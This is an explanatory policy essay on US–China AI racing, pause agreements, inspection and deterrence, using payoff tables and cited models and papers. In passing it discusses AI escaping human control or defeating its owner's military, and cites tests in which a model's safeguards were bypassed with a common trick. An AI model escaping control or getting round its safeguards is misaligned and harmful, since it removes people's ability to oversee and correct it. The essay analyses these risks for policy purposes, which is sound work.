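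The American and Chinese objections are therefore both reasonable, but they apply to different agreements. Negotiators could try to share the losses, for example by having the United States accept that the two countries' models would become equally good and China accept that American companies would have more chips for serving customers. China would still worry that when the agreement ended, the country with more chips could start the largest training run.

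### How much trust would an agreement need?

A prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, can look the same from outside as an assurance game. In an assurance game, each country prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race.

The payoffs below form an assurance game. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

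| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A country that races while its rival holds back wins, but it also faces a greater risk of disaster, so its payoff is 3 rather than 4. A country that holds back alone gets nothing.

Let p be the chance that the rival complies. The expected value of holding back is 4p, and that of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p > 2 + p, or when p is more than 2/3.

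Inspectors can lower this figure even if they cannot prevent cheating. If they report it early, the country that held back can resume racing before it has fallen far behind. Suppose this raises its payoff from 0 to 1.5. The expected payoff from holding back is then 4p + 1.5(1 − p), which is higher than that from racing when p is more than 1/3.

Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival pays 5. A country would then race even if it were certain of its rival's compliance, because complying would pay only 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone would not be enough and the agreement would need penalties, such as a loss of trade or chips. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 2 to bring the average payoff from cheating below 4. Early detection can protect the other country and also make cheating less rewarding, because the other country's return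 to racing would hurt the cheat.

Whether a government values racing against a restrained rival at 3 or 5 depends largely on how dangerous it thinks uncontrolled AI would be. Bessent's remark about pausing could fit either game. Better inspection might change his mind if he would accept a pause that China also accepted, but not if he thinks nothing matters as much as winning.

### Is self-interest enough?

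The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other, as long as both understand what they would lose if AI escaped human control. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The center suspects that Party leaders worry most about an American company rushing out a dangerous model, because they believe they can manage Chinese companies.

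That gives Beijing a good reason to want American restraint, but a weaker reason to restrain Chinese companies. A government that fears only its rival's accidents would like its rival to stop while its own companies carry on. Self-interest leads both countries to hold back only if each also fears its own AI.

The Center for American Progress made five proposals for the September talks. The two governments have adopted the easier parts.

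| Proposal | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems | A channel for incidents, with no published rules for using it |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general AI dialogue, with a session due in November |
| Both countries publish their latest research on controlling AI | No commitment |
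| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | Two separate texts promising a dialogue on risks and benefits |

The proposal to publish research depends least on Chinese cooperation. The Center for American Progress points out that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China does not, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their open-weight models safer. However, Stafford and colleagues' race model shows that better safety methods can also encourage a country to use a technology it would otherwise have left alone.

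### Can the leader afford to slow down?

Modest safety rules would barely reduce the American lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the safety measures people are proposing would reduce it by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. Even if the advantage were only fivefold, a 2 per cent reduction would leave it at 4.9. This is a convincing answer to people who oppose testing and audits because of China, but it does not cover a long pause, which would reduce the lead far more.

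The blog post *America First* asks whether the United States could slow China down by slowing itself. Many Americans who fear that China will overtake them also think Chinese companies progress by copying American models. If they are right, fewer new American models would also slow China's progress, even without a treaty. Copying could help China catch up but not get much further, so American officials who call distillation, a form of copying, the main reason for China's progress should be less afraid of a pause. But Chinese companies also have good engineers and ideas of their own, so relying on this effect would be a considerable risk for the United States.

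Roussel and colleagues built a mathematical model of when a pause serves a country's own interests. Two countries each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a country more likely to win but gives its AI a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts everyone. The model measures the severity of that catastrophe against the value of winning safely, so a severity of 5 means that the catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning safely would be good.

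Their formulas give the results below for a winner-takes-all race that the stronger country usually wins. In the second row, the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries made the same choice.

| | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
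| One clearly ahead | Cost below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Evenly matched countries that moderately fear a catastrophe are in an assurance game, where they can pause if they trust each other. When one country is clearly ahead, Bessent's prediction can come true, with the leader pausing and the follower racing. But the leader then pauses out of self-interest, because it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning and avoids adding to the danger.

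The leader keeps such good odds because "pausing" in this model means developing AI more slowly, with full precautions. A real moratorium would stop the work entirely and give the follower a much better chance. The model also has only two countries, each treated as a single decision-maker that chooses once.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would make a stable pause more likely. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in 2025, so the trend among governments is less steady than Roussel and colleagues suggest.

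### Would winning be worth it?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Racing would then create three dangers.

- **War.** China would have reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished its superintelligence. Secrecy would not solve this. If Chinese spies could steal the research, the United States would lose its lead, and if they could not, China would be more tempted to attack.
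- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's. It would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage, leaving little time to learn how to control it.
- **Dictatorship.** The few people who controlled the system would have as much power over Americans as over China. An American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

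Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in an assurance game (they call it a "trust dilemma"), and that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

An example in their paper shows how much confidence an agreement might need. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build. Holding back would be the better choice only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one. If the risks of war and dictatorship raised the total danger of building to 40 per cent, that threshold would fall to 60 per cent.

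This argument works well against people who think superintelligence would let one country dominate the world. It works less well against a government that wants only a modest military or commercial advantage, because racing for that would also be less dangerous.

Inspection may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expected. They cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a country's security. Katzke and Futerman hoped a project to build superintelligence would avoid this problem because it would be separate from the civilian economy. But the companies with the most advanced models now sell AI to millions of customers, which makes it harder to inspect the dangerous work without also seeing the commercial work.

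### Keep the lead and set the rules later

People who want the United States to secure its lead before negotiating with China expect to get better terms that way. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) proposes tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, which Anthropic thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic wants democracies to write the rules for AI, and fears that authoritarian governments would use a lead to automate repression.

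Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing. It says Chinese developers are already less careful, and that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

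Bessent holds a similar view of negotiations. In May he said that China would probably not be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead. He wanted to apply American practices and values and "roll those out to the world" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A month later he said that China was willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to an article on the website of Senator Banks's office (2026).

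The lead-first strategy assumes that export controls will hold China back, that the United States will use the extra time for safety, and that China will later accept rules written by a stronger rival. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, doubt that controls can do more than delay China in acquiring very powerful AI. They also warn that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to the Party's rule, it might speed up plans to invade Taiwan or put its resources behind one national AI company.

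A bigger problem is that the time for restraint may never come. If the United States has to stay ahead to keep China negotiating, it cannot give up its lead by slowing down. Even a two-year lead would cover less than half of the four years and three months that the common rule adds in Gan's race model.

It is also unclear how much the lead helps in negotiations. The United States had better models and strict chip controls in May 2024, when the Geneva talks produced no agreement. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Tighter controls would probably weaken those competitors, which is a reason to check Anthropic's claims carefully, though the figures on safety testing would be worrying whoever published them.

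### Threaten to sabotage a dangerous project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, if one country tried to control a dominant AI, others would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, by bombing its data centres. Each country would know this and so would not try.

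This plan is attractive because it needs no treaty and very little trust. In the payoff example, sabotage makes racing less rewarding. The United States and China already have the hackers and missiles the plan requires.

But the threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing and recognise when it has gone too far. That is harder to recognise with AI than with a nuclear explosion, because AI improves gradually and no single training run may look decisive. A government might act too late to stop the project, or so early that it starts a war over an ordinary model. Sabotage might also fail if the developer had already copied the model weights to another site.

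An opinion article in the South China Morning Post calls the result "a profoundly uneasy balance" that could escalate into war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. It also lists critics of the plan, including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has proposed changes to help it meet the conditions for deterrence. Better information about the other country's data centres would reduce the chance of a mistaken attack, so deterrence would need much of the same monitoring as a treaty.

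### Agree only on the worst dangers

Beall wants the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and tighten its export controls, but also to set a "competition floor" by working with China against the use of AI as a weapon and against AI that escapes human control. He hoped the two presidents would leave their May summit with one sentence acknowledging these risks and an official on each side to deal with them.

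Such agreements are easy to reach because the parties give up little. Brundage and Werner also want the United States to compete and cooperate at the same time, as it did with the Soviet Union on nuclear technology, but they admit that safety and capability are hard to separate in practice.

Beall's plan deals poorly with runaway AI for the same reason. If developing AI as fast as possible makes a loss of control likely, the United States would, by racing above the floor, create the danger the floor was meant to prevent. A warning channel would help after an accident but would not give anyone more time to avoid one.

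The South China Morning Post article proposes a conditional treaty to deal with the risk that restraint would hand the lead to a rival. Companies could develop AI freely until their models came close to being able to cause a global disaster, when limits would apply. A network of national AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would judge when a model had reached that point. Governments that disagree about when superintelligence will arrive could still sign, since the treaty would impose no limits if it never arrived.

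The two governments would have to agree on the tests beforehand and let outsiders run them. The treaty would be hardest to obey when one country was about to build the most valuable technology in the world. If the US were that country, Bessent's successor would have to stop American companies and trust China to stop too. Bessent said in November that more advanced AI would require managing new kinds of risk, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
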